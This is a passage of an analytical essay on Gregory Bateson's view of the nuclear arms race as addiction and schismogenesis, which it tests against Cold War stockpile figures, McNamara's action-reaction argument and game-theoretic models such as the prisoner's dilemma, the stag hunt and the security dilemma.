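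Bateson wrote that the atomic business was an addiction at several levels, from the international and the military down to the family and the individual. At each level people depended on one another and distrusted one another, and nobody could take a foot off the accelerator, which they called the brake. He repeated a remark by Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos during the war, that the world was heading for hell at high speed, with a positive acceleration and probably a positive rate of change of acceleration. This description would fit exponential growth, in which the speed, the acceleration and its rate of change all keep rising, but not a race in which each side added the same number of weapons every year, since that has no acceleration.

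The letter mainly proposed research. Bateson thought that adaptation, acclimation and addiction in individuals were visible signs of one underlying process, and that wars, arms races and schismogenesis were comparable processes in nations and groups. He wanted the university to study what controls all of them, starting from Richardson, game theory and the mathematics of systems that act on themselves. If nobody controlled them, he wrote, they ended in the psychotic ward or in the "double death" of Lewis Carroll's bread-and-butterfly, an insect in *Through the Looking-Glass* that has a lump of sugar for a head and lives on weak tea with cream. It starves without tea, but its head would presumably dissolve in any tea it found.

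The grouping is only an analogy. Bateson offered it as a topic for study and did not show that a body getting used to a drug and two governments getting used to missiles follow the same laws. He was firmer in warning that scientists who split a system into two opposed parts would end up with a theoretical basis for blaming one of them, whether the Russians, the hippies or themselves. As far as the magazine's editor knew, nobody acted on the letter.

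### The letter of March 1979

Bateson developed the comparison with addiction in his letter of 23 March 1979 to his fellow Regents, who were about to decide whether to break with the laboratories. The three footnotes in the *CoEvolution Quarterly* text refer to John Maynard Keynes's *The Economic Consequences of the Peace*, to Richardson's monograph and Bateson's 1946 article, and to *Naven*.

Bateson began by saying that he was not a pacifist. He had carried arms in the OSS and would not have hesitated to use them, and the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had arguably saved his life. He had been under fire off the Batoe Islands in August 1945 when the enemy suddenly stopped firing, and a few hours later he learned that the war was over. He called death trivial, an ecological necessity. He cared instead about suffering, and about any addiction that led to more suffering later.

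The letter centres on deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, which Bateson analysed in terms of feedback. Supporters of deterrence assume that relations between nations are self-correcting, so that adding weapons brings a reaction that reduces the danger. Bateson accepted that this happens in the short run. But he argued that each threat also leaves both sides stronger than before, which makes the system less stable and any explosion bigger.

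Bateson thought the comparison between arms races and addiction was more than a figure of speech. Each dose of a drug relieves the same distress as the last, but the body adapts, so the same relief takes a larger dose. In an arms race, the rival's response has the same effect as the body's adaptation. A hundred missiles deter less once the other side has a hundred of its own, so a country needs more missiles to feel as safe as before.

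The likeness has a weak point that Bateson did not discuss. A bottle of whisky does not react when a drinker gives it up, but a government that stops building weapons has to reckon with a rival that may relax or may see an opportunity. Bateson had drawn this distinction himself in 1971, but he left it out of the main text of the letter, although he returned to the two patterns in a footnote. He also compared the danger to the brush on Californian hillsides, which grows taller when people go to great expense to prevent fires, so that the fire is worse when lightning finally strikes. But brush grows by itself, whereas weapons accumulate only if somebody decides to build them.

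Whether Bateson's argument about deterrence succeeds depends on quantities he did not estimate. If more weapons cut the yearly chance of a nuclear war from 2 per cent to 1 per cent but made the war three times as destructive, the expected loss each year would rise by half, and he would be right. If they cut the chance to 0.5 per cent, the expected loss would fall by a quarter, and the supporters of deterrence would be right.

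He also ridiculed the idea that people could put off Armageddon for ever by temporary measures. At a steady risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of a war within a century is about 63 per cent, and it keeps rising towards certainty. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by a twentieth every year, the chance that war ever happens is only about 18 per cent, so postponement can work indefinitely if the risk falls fast enough. Bateson claimed that each move made the system more unstable, which amounts to saying that the risk was not falling. This was the step in his argument that most needed evidence.

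Bateson's second argument was that a nation that treats its rival as an enemy creates the conditions in which the rival behaves like one, and this behaviour then confirms the distrust. He quoted a schizophrenic patient who had once told him: "If it's not the way I want it, I'll prove it." He wrote that the proof is especially convincing when the partner is willing to act as a mirror image. The 1958 epilogue to *Naven* describes the same loop of deutero-learning in boastful men. Bateson argued for the mechanism but did not show how much of the hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union came from it. He added that the Russians were perhaps always willing to behave as badly as the Americans, and sometimes worse. If they would have done so without any American provocation, the distrust was partly accurate.

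In a short letter, as in a 1966 lecture, Bateson traced the Second World War back to the Treaty of Versailles. He wrote that the Germans had laid down their arms in 1918 trusting the terms of the armistice, and that the peace treaty had then treacherously punished them. He believed that this had created the conditions for a national psychosis and for Hitler, and that by then only force could deal with it. The wolves fit this account, though he did not use them to explain Versailles. One side signaled surrender, and the winners treated its weakness as a chance to dominate. His account is sweeping for a short letter, and it leaves out the economic depression between the treaty and Hitler's rise to power. It also assigns a good deal of blame, though Bateson had told Saxon scientists that they should get beyond blame.

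In a footnote at the end of the letter, Bateson restated his theory that in both kinds of schismogenesis each side responds to a perceived difference between the opponents, and that the two kinds differ only in sign. This creates a difficulty for the rest of the letter, because symmetrical rivals who judged each other correctly would end up equal. The endless accumulation that alarmed Bateson requires something more, such as each side habitually overestimating the other. The word "perceived" allows for this, but he did not spell it out.

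Bateson thought that a vote by the Regents could do very little to slow the arms race, and that the most they could do was avoid taking part in it. His case for acting was that a university teaches by example. Many people in high places had picked up their habits of thought as students, and an institution that helped to build the weapons was teaching the next generation to think the same way. The board voted that July, and Bateson's side lost by about two to one.

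## Whether the Cold War build-up was a runaway

In 1979, Bateson told his fellow Regents that each new threat left both superpowers stronger than before. He gave no figures, and the two governments kept most of theirs secret. The United States has since declassified annual figures for its nuclear stockpile, and researchers have estimated the size of the Soviet one. These figures can be used to examine whether the build-up behaved as a runaway should.

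In a symmetrical runaway, each side should add arms in response to the other at a growing pace until something stops them. Two rising curves are weak evidence of this, because both sides could be responding to something else, like the two villages that raised their fences against a third. Better evidence comes from the timing of each side's moves and from what one side did when the other slowed its build-up.

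### The warhead counts

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) lists the size of the American stockpile for every year from 1962 to 2023. Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles* gives American totals alongside estimates for the Soviet Union and Russia. The estimates for 2026 come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (2025) by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, who keep their figures up to date.

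| Year | United States | Soviet Union / Russia | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | 2,622 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,144 | 37,283 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,235 | 46,754 |
| 1985 | 23,368 | 38,582 | 61,950 |
| 1995 | 10,904 | 18,179 | 29,083 |
| 2005 | 8,360 | 7,000 | 15,360 |
| 2015 | 4,571 | 4,500 | 9,071 |
| 2026 | 3,700 | 4,400 | 8,100 |

The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967. The Soviet stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it peaked at between 40,000 and 45,000. Estimates differ partly because some include retired warheads waiting for dismantlement. The Brookings Institution's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998) estimated that the Soviet Union had 4,277 of these in 1986.

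Up to 1965 the growth looks like a runaway. Between 1955 and 1965, American warheads doubled about every 2.7 years and Soviet ones about every two years. If the combined total had kept growing at that pace, it would have reached about 7.5 million by 1985, but it reached only about 62,000. The Soviet arsenal added more warheads in each decade than in the one before (about 5,900, then 13,100, then 19,300), but its doubling time lengthened from two years to six and then to ten. The American arsenal stopped growing, and by the time Bateson wrote his letter it had shrunk for four years in a row.

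The American peak allows a simple test of Richardson's equation, dx/dt = ky − ax + g. In 1967 the stockpile was almost constant, so threat (ky) and grievance (g) must have roughly balanced fatigue (ax). By 1975 the Soviet arsenal was much bigger, increasing the threat, and the American one was smaller by about 3,700 warheads, reducing the fatigue. Both changes push dx/dt above zero for any positive k and a, so the American stockpile should have been growing again. Instead it shrank in each of the next seven years. A delay in the American response would not explain this, because the Soviet total had been rising all along. The equation could still fit if American grievances fell during détente, the easing of relations in the 1970s, but then détente would explain the decline and the equation would only describe it.

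Bateson's rivalry term, in which each side responds to the other's lead, fits better for a while. The United States was ahead in the late 1960s and eased off, while the Soviet Union was behind and hurried to catch up. Sometime between 1975 and 1985, the Soviet Union overtook the United States. Under this term it should then have slowed down, but it kept building until 1986. The United States should have started to catch up, but its total stayed between about 22,900 and 24,100 warheads from 1980 to 1988.

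A count of warheads may be the wrong measure, since an artillery shell counts the same as a warhead that can destroy a city. The United States had thousands of short-range weapons, and could retire many of them while its long-range forces became more dangerous. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) gives figures for land-based intercontinental missiles. By the mid-1970s the United States had finished fitting its Minuteman III missiles with several warheads that could strike separate targets, and its land-based force carried about 2,200 warheads. The Soviet Union first deployed such a missile in 1974, and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year. By this measure the 1970s look much more like a race, with the Americans moving first.

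Comparing military spending avoids having to add up unlike weapons, but the Soviet Union kept its real budget secret. The researchers who got disappointing results when they applied Richardson's equations to the two superpowers' budgets therefore had to rely on outside estimates of Soviet spending.

### McNamara's action and reaction

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, gave the best-known official account of the arms race as a loop. In the speech now known as *Mutual Deterrence*, given to newspaper editors and publishers in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, he explained why he had been slow to build an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which would shoot down incoming missiles. He said he was worried about the "action-reaction phenomenon", not the money.

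The argument has several steps:

1. Each superpower deters the other by being able to strike back after an attack.
2. If the United States built a heavy ABM system, fewer Soviet missiles would get through.
3. The Soviet Union could then no longer count on its ability to strike back.
4. It would therefore build enough extra missiles to cancel out the American advantage.
5. The United States would have spent a great deal of money and be no safer, while facing more missiles than before.

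This differs from a boasting match because it is a defence that provokes the other side. The Soviet government would react to the shield's effect on its deterrent, even if the Americans had no wish to attack. McNamara had made the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, that June. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused".

McNamara announced a limited ABM system in the same speech in which he argued against building one. *Action, Reaction* (2014), a short Arms Control Wonk article, calls the speech "deeply conflicted" and refers readers to an essay on domestic politics in the Johnson administration for an explanation. It also notes that the system's stated target was China. According to the U.S. State Department's history of the period, McNamara had advised President Johnson against deployment even though he thought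 that Congress might "crucify" him for testifying against a full system. The Soviet Union was also deploying an ABM system, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). The American decision therefore had at least three possible causes: the Soviet system, the Chinese threat and Congress. The dates alone might suggest that the United States was simply matching the Soviet Union.

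McNamara also admitted in the speech that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) gives the estimates that misled American planners. In 1955 they expected the Soviet Union to have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960, and in 1957 they forecast 1,000 missiles and other delivery vehicles by mid-1961. Overhead reconnaissance gradually revealed that the Soviet force was small and primitive and that the United States had an enormous lead.

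The error was far larger than the 10 per cent that was enough to produce a runaway in Richardson's equations. But the American stockpile grew by another 5,600 warheads between 1962 and 1965, after the error had come to light, which suggests that the error was not the main cause of the build-up. Some of that growth may have come from orders placed during the scare, since factories and missile programmes take time to slow down, but the rest needs another explanation.

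American forecasters made the same kind of error in the 1970s. Some intelligence projections put the number of Soviet warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles as high as 14,000 by the mid-1980s. Many American planners feared that these missiles would soon be able to destroy most of the Minuteman force in its silos, a danger known as the "window of vulnerability". On his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2008), Podvig reported his finding that the United States had seriously overestimated the Soviet missiles and that the window never existed. These errors are not a fair sample of all forecasts, since people remember false alarms better than estimates that were about right or too low. But they do show that the United States could react to a Soviet force that existed only in its forecasts.

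### Racing against oneself

An older criticism of the action-reaction account is that the build-up came mainly from pressures within each superpower. In *The Urge to Compete*, Colin Gray (1974), a strategist with little faith in arms control, quoted the scientist Jerome Wiesner's remark that each superpower "is running an arms race with itself". Gray noted that for the agencies of the American defence department, the Soviet Union served mainly to make spending look legitimate, and that their real contest was with one another and with the budget office.

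Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, took a similar view of the numbers. The United States made about 66,500 nuclear weapons of roughly 100 types, and he gave three main reasons: rivalry between the armed services, a belief that nuclear superiority would bring security, and what he called a "hyperactive" definition of deterrence. The pursuit of superiority depends on the size of Soviet forces, but rivalry between the services does not, at least directly. If the navy wants missiles because the air force has them, the services cite the Soviet threat only to justify their requests to Congress.

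The rivalry between the armed services may also be symmetrical schismogenesis, inside one government. The services were formal equals, each could point to what the others had, and none could withdraw because they drew on the same budget. Bateson's definition would apply to them unchanged. But one legislature controlled that budget, an outside restraint that the superpowers did not have.

The early figures favour a domestic explanation. In 1955 the United States had twelve times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and in 1965, after adding more than 28,000, it still had five times as many. The National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) estimated that the Americans led in numbers by six to ten years throughout the build-up. That lag is consistent with the Soviet Union following while the United States built for its own reasons. It is equally consistent with neither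 following the other, since both had similar physicists and generals, and the Soviet Union started later and was poorer. Similarly, once engineers knew how to put several warheads on one missile, both governments did it within a few years of each other, but either might have done so without a rival's example.

In *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982), Gray argued that Soviet forces followed the five-year plans that governed the rest of the economy, so the military machine "lumbers rather than thrusts and parries". He thought Soviet planners did respond when the whole American defence effort changed, as it did during the Korean War, and that they adapted particular weapons to the details of particular American ones. But between these two levels, in major programmes such as a new missile, he saw little sign that one side's project had prompted the other's. Most of McNamara's argument was about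 this middle level.

His best case was the American ABM system called Safeguard. In 1969 and 1970 its opponents argued that it would provoke the Soviet Union to build more offensive missiles. A 1972 treaty then severely limited ABM systems, and little of Safeguard was built. The Soviet Union still built forces that would have been well suited to overwhelming it. This is close to the test for the villages and their fences, because one side kept building after the other had largely stopped.

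The test is less clear-cut than Gray presented it, though. Missiles that entered service in 1974 must have been designed years earlier, when the Soviet Union still had every reason to expect a large American shield. The delay between ordering a weapon and deploying it makes a reaction to an old threat look like no reaction. Gray also argued that the Soviet government was willing to sign the treaty because it was nearly ten years behind in ABM technology and the treaty ended a contest it was losing. On that account, signing was itself a response to the American programme.

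Gray thought that each superpower armed according to its own "strategic culture", and that American analysts wrongly assumed the Soviet Union reasoned as they did. The idea is close to Bateson's *ethos*, but Bateson used ethos to explain how people escalated together, whereas Gray used strategic culture to argue that the two sides were hardly responding to each other. Gray also mentioned the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter's argument that the term "arms race" misled as much as it informed, and suggested that the concept might be mainly a metaphor.

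### Whether arms races end in war

A runaway can end in a breakdown, and the breakdown people feared was war. Richardson had counted only three great arms races, but Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, counted thirteen since 1840, beginning with a naval contest between France and England. He defined an arms race as a competitive peacetime increase in arms by two states or coalitions with conflicting purposes or mutual fears. He excluded arming for other reasons, such as creating jobs, and so did not count the American naval expansion of the 1880s and 1890s, which apparently had nothing to do with any other power.

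Huntington thought that war was more likely in short races than in long ones, and in races over numbers than in races over quality. A race over numbers strains each side more every year, whereas in a race over quality each side replaces one generation of weapons with the next. He also identified two dangerous moments. The first comes when the challenged state responds to the challenger's first increases, and the second when it makes frantic, belated efforts to recover its position after the challenger has caught up.

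The Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987 and added a table of how each race had ended, based partly on the judgement of the scholar Charles Fairbanks. Five of the races ended in war after 3 to 7 years, three ended through arms control after 6 to 14 years, and four petered out after 14 to 26 years. The editors counted five in this last group in their summary, but the table lists four. The thirteenth race, between the superpowers, had by then lasted 40 years.

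Five of the thirteen races ended in war within their first seven years, a period that adds up to 78 years across all the races. The seven races that went on longer lasted another 97 years in total, and none ended in war. On these figures, the yearly risk of war does seem to fall as a race goes on.

This evidence is thin. The five races that ended in war led to only two wars, four of them to the Second World War, so they are more like two observations than five. Much also depends on how the editors classified each case. They listed the naval race between England and Germany as having petered out in 1912, although the two countries went to war in 1914. Gray noted that John Mueller had criticized Huntington for this date, and that there was a good argument for extending the race to 1914. If the race is counted as ending in war, the average length of the races that did so rises from 4.6 years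 to 6.5.

The editors' classification of the Cold War as a basically qualitative arms race, and therefore a safer one by Huntington's rule, is also doubtful. The American stockpile grew nearly thirteenfold in the decade before 1965, so for about twenty years the race was clearly quantitative.

Gray's more basic objection was that states that think they may fight each other will prepare to fight, so some arms races will come before wars even if the arms do nothing to cause them. To isolate the effect of the arms, one would need to compare pairs of states with equally bitter quarrels, some of which armed against each other and some of which did not. Huntington's list contains only races, so it can't provide this comparison and can only suggest which races are more dangerous than others.

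### What slowed the build-up

Bateson looked for restraints that grew stronger as a rivalry grew. The Cold War had a few possible examples, and the stockpile figures give some idea of how well they worked.

In the 1960s McNamara's analysts asked how much destruction the United States needed to be able to inflict after suffering an attack, and concluded that explosive power equal to 400 one-megaton bombs would be enough. Beyond that point each extra weapon added less, because it would mostly hit places already destroyed. These diminishing returns are the kind of link that Bateson thought a self-correcting loop needed. The rival's forces still matter under this standard, since the required weapons must survive an attack and get past any defences, but the size of its stockpile matters less. The American stockpile levelled off between 1965 and 1967, when the standard was in use. Gray thought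 that politics, at home and between the superpowers, soon wrecked the theory behind it.

Another restraint was deliberate conciliation. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. A government would announce a small friendly step, carry it out on schedule and invite the other side to reply, without making the step depend on a reply. If the rival answered in kind, the next step could be larger. The government would keep enough weapons to defend itself throughout. The method reverses schismogenesis by making each concession the standard for the next.

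Something like this happened the following year, in what the sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called the Kennedy experiment. On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union and said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech. Within two weeks the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, and in August they signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. In the autumn Kennedy approved sales of American wheat to the Soviet Union, a form of dependence that Bateson would have expected to ease a symmetrical rivalry. These steps came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the superpowers close to war. They are the nearest thing in the record to a thermostat, because the danger itself prompted the moves that reduced it.

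The sequence hardly affected the arsenals. The American stockpile grew by about 1,300 warheads in the fiscal year after the speech and by about 1,700 the year after that, and the Soviet stockpile more than tripled in the following decade. Both governments kept testing underground. The sequence may well have lowered the chance of war, which matters more than the number of warheads, but hostility can hold steady or fall while the number of weapons rises, and Richardson's use of a single number for each side obscures this.

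The ABM Treaty of 1972 was meant to break one link in McNamara's loop. If neither side could build much of a missile shield, neither would need extra missiles to get through it. The treaty did limit shields, but the American stockpile rose by about 2,000 warheads in the next two years. Gray generally thought that agreements of the 1970s only recorded the existing balance. In 1974 he also suspected that the first set had encouraged competition in technology, and he cited the naval treaty of 1922 as a precedent. That treaty limited battleships, and within two years the signatories were building cruisers up to the largest size it allowed. Bateson had expected the atomic bomb to shift rivalry elsewhere in much the same way.

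The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further by abolishing a whole class of weapons, ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors could check that the missiles were gone, so neither side had to rely on the sort of guesswork that had produced the missile gap. But the treaty can account for only a small part of the fall in warheads. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, pointed out that arms control agreements had not required anyone to destroy warheads, and had traditionally ignored short-range weapons and those in storage.

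Most of the reduction came in the 1990s, and the steepest part began without a treaty. In autumn 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev answered within days with similar cuts. The American stockpile fell by 5,300 warheads in one fiscal year. The exchange was close to what Osgood had recommended, and this time the arsenals did shrink. But by then the political quarrel was nearly over. The Soviet Union had already lost its allies in eastern Europe, and it dissolved that December.

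Economic strain is the restraint in Richardson's equations, and many people credit it with ending the race. The Soviet figures give this explanation limited support. The arsenal's percentage growth slowed, as it would if rising costs were restraining it. But the number of warheads added each decade kept rising, and the total began to fall only after Gorbachev took office. Gray, writing in 1982, denied that the Soviet government shared the American wish to reduce the burden of defence. The figures would show the same downturn whether the cost had become unbearable or a new leader minded it more than his predecessors had.

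### Stockpiles without limits

The last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, New START, expired in February 2026. Its central limits were 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. Russian officials said they would keep to these limits as long as the United States did. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to go on observing them. Trump's secretary of state called instead for a new kind of arms control that included China.

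On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen, where they repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). No negotiations were under way at the start of December.

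Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, wrote that the world was last without limits on nuclear weapons in 1972. She estimated that the two countries could deploy hundreds more weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years, mostly because they have so many in storage. This would be a faster start than any in the 1950s, when they had to build each new warhead.

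So far warhead numbers have changed little. Kristensen and colleagues put the world total at 12,187 at the start of 2026, of which 9,745 were in military stockpiles. The total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling weapons they retired long ago. The number available for use is rising again. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, found a slight increase in Russia's stockpile, to about 4,400. The large increase in short-range weapons that the Pentagon had predicted five years earlier had not happened, so another forecast of a Russian build-up has so far proved too high.

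China's arsenal is growing much faster, from about 350 warheads in 2020 to 620 in 2026, a rate that would double it about every seven years. China can't be copying an American or Russian increase in numbers, because those numbers have hardly risen. It may be reacting to the size of the two larger arsenals, as Richardson's original equation allows, or to missile defences. In 2013 Kristensen and Norris suggested that stronger American defences in the Pacific could lead China to put several warheads on each missile, which is McNamara's loop with a different rival. If the United States and Russia respond to China's growth, the race will have three sides, which Richardson found harder to keep stable than two.

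### What the figures cannot separate

The years before about 1965 are the only period in which both sides' warhead counts grew as a runaway requires. In those years each side also had a dangerous rival, the American services were competing for missions, planners overestimated Soviet forces, and factories were learning to make warheads in bulk. Any one of these would have accelerated the growth, and the counts alone cannot show how much each contributed.

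After 1967 the American warhead total levelled off and fell while the Soviet total kept climbing. Mutual reaction to numbers cannot produce that pattern on its own, so something else influenced at least one side. A standard of sufficiency would explain the American levelling off and decline. Five-year plans, a wish for superiority or a fear of American technology would each explain the Soviet increase, and all three would produce much the same warhead counts.

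The 1990s provide another partial test, because the rivalry ended while both sides still had large arsenals. If hostility was the main cause, the American stockpile should have kept shrinking after the Soviet Union disappeared. It fell by 38 per cent between 1989 and 1992, but then only from 11,511 warheads in 1993 to 10,457 in 2002. Russia's fell by more than half over roughly the same period. The long American plateau suggests that habit and bureaucracy can keep an arsenal in place without much of an enemy. But Russia still had about 18,000 warheads in 1995, and a cautious planner could have cited them as a reason to wait. The United States cut its stockpile by another 43 per cent between 2003 and 2007, and no comparable change in its relations with Russia explains the timing.

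## Game-theoretic accounts of arms races

Richardson's equations describe how quickly two nations arm, but not what either nation is trying to achieve. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, starts from those aims. A *game* consists of the players, the choices open to each of them and the result of every combination of choices. A *payoff* is a number for how much a player values a result, with higher numbers for results the player prefers. An *equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

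Governments sometimes reason this way without the mathematics. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable advantage over Russia. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be wasted. The memorandum recommended that Britain build, and never mentioned the possibility that neither country would.

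### Two games with different remedies

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to arm or hold back. The payoffs below come from Yoder and Haynes's *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), with A's payoff first in each pair.

| A's choice | B's choice | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Hold back | Arm | −1, 2 | −1, 1 |
| Arm | Hold back | 2, −1 | 1, −1 |
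| Arm | Arm | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The *prisoner's dilemma* is named after a story about two suspects, each of whom does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does. In the arms-race version, if B holds back, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 0 by arming and −1 by holding back. A therefore does better by arming whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In the only equilibrium, both arm and get 0, although each would get 1 if both held back.

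A promise to hold back does not help, because each side would gain by breaking it. Reassurance makes matters worse, since a state that is certain its rival will hold back can get 2 by arming. The remedy is an authority that can enforce restraint. If it fined a state 1.5 points for arming, arming alone would bring only 0.5, and arming against an armed rival would bring −1.5, so holding back would be better in both cases. Sovereign states usually have no such authority above them.

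The *stag hunt* comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit, and then the rest get nothing. In the arms version, two states, A and B, each prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. If B holds back, A gets 2 by holding back too and 1 by arming. If B arms, A gets 0 by arming and −1 by holding back. There are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both arm.

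A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, and arming is worth *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is more than one half. No fine is necessary, because each side does better to hold back if its rival does. The remedy is assurance, such as an inspection that lets each side see that the other's factories are idle.

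The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ only in whether a state prefers arming alone to mutual restraint. An observer who saw both states arming could not tell which game they were playing. *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2006), a review of a book by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, notes that scholars usually assume a prisoner's dilemma. Scholars who are wrong about a particular rivalry will look for ways to punish cheating when the two governments mainly need a reason to trust each other.

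How much trust a stag hunt requires also depends on how much a state would lose by holding back alone. A would need to be more than one-sixth sure that B would hold back if the loss were 0.2 points instead of 1, and more than five-sixths sure if it were 5 points. Jervis illustrates this with Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island and could wait until an enemy had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in the affairs of smaller states.

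### When the game repeats

States usually face the same rival year after year, and this can make restraint stable even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state holds back until the other arms, then arms forever. Suppose also that each year's payoff is worth a fraction *w* as much as the previous year's, because governments care less about the distant future or because the relationship may end.

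A state that goes on holding back gets 1 + *w* + *w*² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − *w*). A state that arms now gets 2 this year and nothing afterwards. Holding back is at least as good as arming if 1/(1 − *w*) is at least 2, which means that *w* must be at least one half. At *w* = 0.9, holding back yields 10. At *w* = 0.4, it yields about 1.7, so a state would do better to arm.

This result assumes that the punishment never ends. If the victim rearmed for one year and then forgave the cheat, the cheat would gain one point this year and lose only *w* points next year, so it would still come out ahead. Two years of punishment are enough to deter cheating if *w* + *w*² is at least 1, which requires *w* to be about 0.62 or more. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, even if punishment never ends. If a state could arm for two years before its rival noticed, *w* would have to be at least about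 0.71, and for four years about 0.84. Inspectors are useful here mainly because they shorten the time a state can cheat undetected, whereas in the stag hunt they reassure a nervous state.

Repetition makes restraint possible but not certain, because both states arming every year is also an equilibrium if each expects the other to do so. If both states knew which year would be the last, nothing would deter them from cheating in that year. They would then have nothing to lose by cheating in the year before it, and so on back to the start.

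Mistakes can also start arms races. If two states followed the unforgiving rule and each wrongly concluded in one year out of twenty that the other had armed, an endless arms race would begin after about ten years on average. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, argue that the two sides can eventually return to cooperation if both know about the mistake. If only one side saw what it took for an attack, the other sees the retaliation as unprovoked and retaliates in turn, which can lead to permanent conflict. They compare this with the tension over Taiwan. When Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island in 2022, most Americans thought the visit fitted the existing arrangements, while China saw it as a major escalation.

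### The security dilemma

In a stag hunt, a player can chase rabbits without meaning to hurt anyone. International politics is harder because of the *security dilemma*, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. Bars on a house's windows protect the owner without threatening the neighbors, but weapons often threaten other states even when they are meant for defense. Britain before 1914 needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. The German fleet also endangered Britain, which had only a small army to meet an invasion.

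Jervis argued that the severity of this dilemma depends on two conditions. One is whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, which can be tested by how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If it must spend 60 cents and both sides want only to restore their safety, a $100 million addition by one side leads the other to add $60 million, then the first to add $36 million, and so on, as total spending approaches $250 million. If it must spend $1.20, the additions grow from $100 million to $120 million to $144 million, and continue without end. This is Richardson's stability condition, with the size of each reaction explained by the cost of offsetting the rival's forces.

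Whether attack or defence has the advantage also affects how a crisis ends. Before 1914 most European leaders believed that whoever attacked first would win quickly, so when war looked likely they had a strong reason to start it. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. Jervis thought that if they had known how strong the defence was, they would have rushed to their own trenches rather than into enemy territory. Governments' beliefs about weapons can therefore matter more than the weapons themselves.

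The other condition is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can show its neighbours that it is buying only defensive weapons. Forts, for example, cannot occupy territory, while heavy mobile guns are especially useful for breaking through forts. But many weapons serve both purposes. Egypt's 1973 attack on Israel depended on anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive, and Hitler built forts in the west to keep France from interfering while he expanded in the east.

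Combining the two conditions gives four situations:

| | Attackers have the advantage | Defenders have the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Arms races are likely, and crises tend to become wars. Europe before 1914 came close to this. | States alarm each other, but all can be fairly safe. Most periods of history were like this. |
| **They look different** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but conquest is possible. | Peaceful states are safe and have no reason to race. |

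Nuclear weapons reverse the usual labels of "offensive" and "defensive". McNamara's argument against missile defence is a case of the security dilemma in which the threatening weapon is a defensive one. Jervis thought that submarine missiles were the best way out of the dilemma. Those of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they could not be used to find the other side's submarines, so each side could ignore how many its rival had.

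The Soviet government apparently did not find this reasoning compelling, since its stockpile was growing. Jervis expected the objection. If leaders or their allies treat the number of missiles as a sign of resolve, the number matters regardless of what engineers say.

### Why the same firmness calms one rival and provokes another

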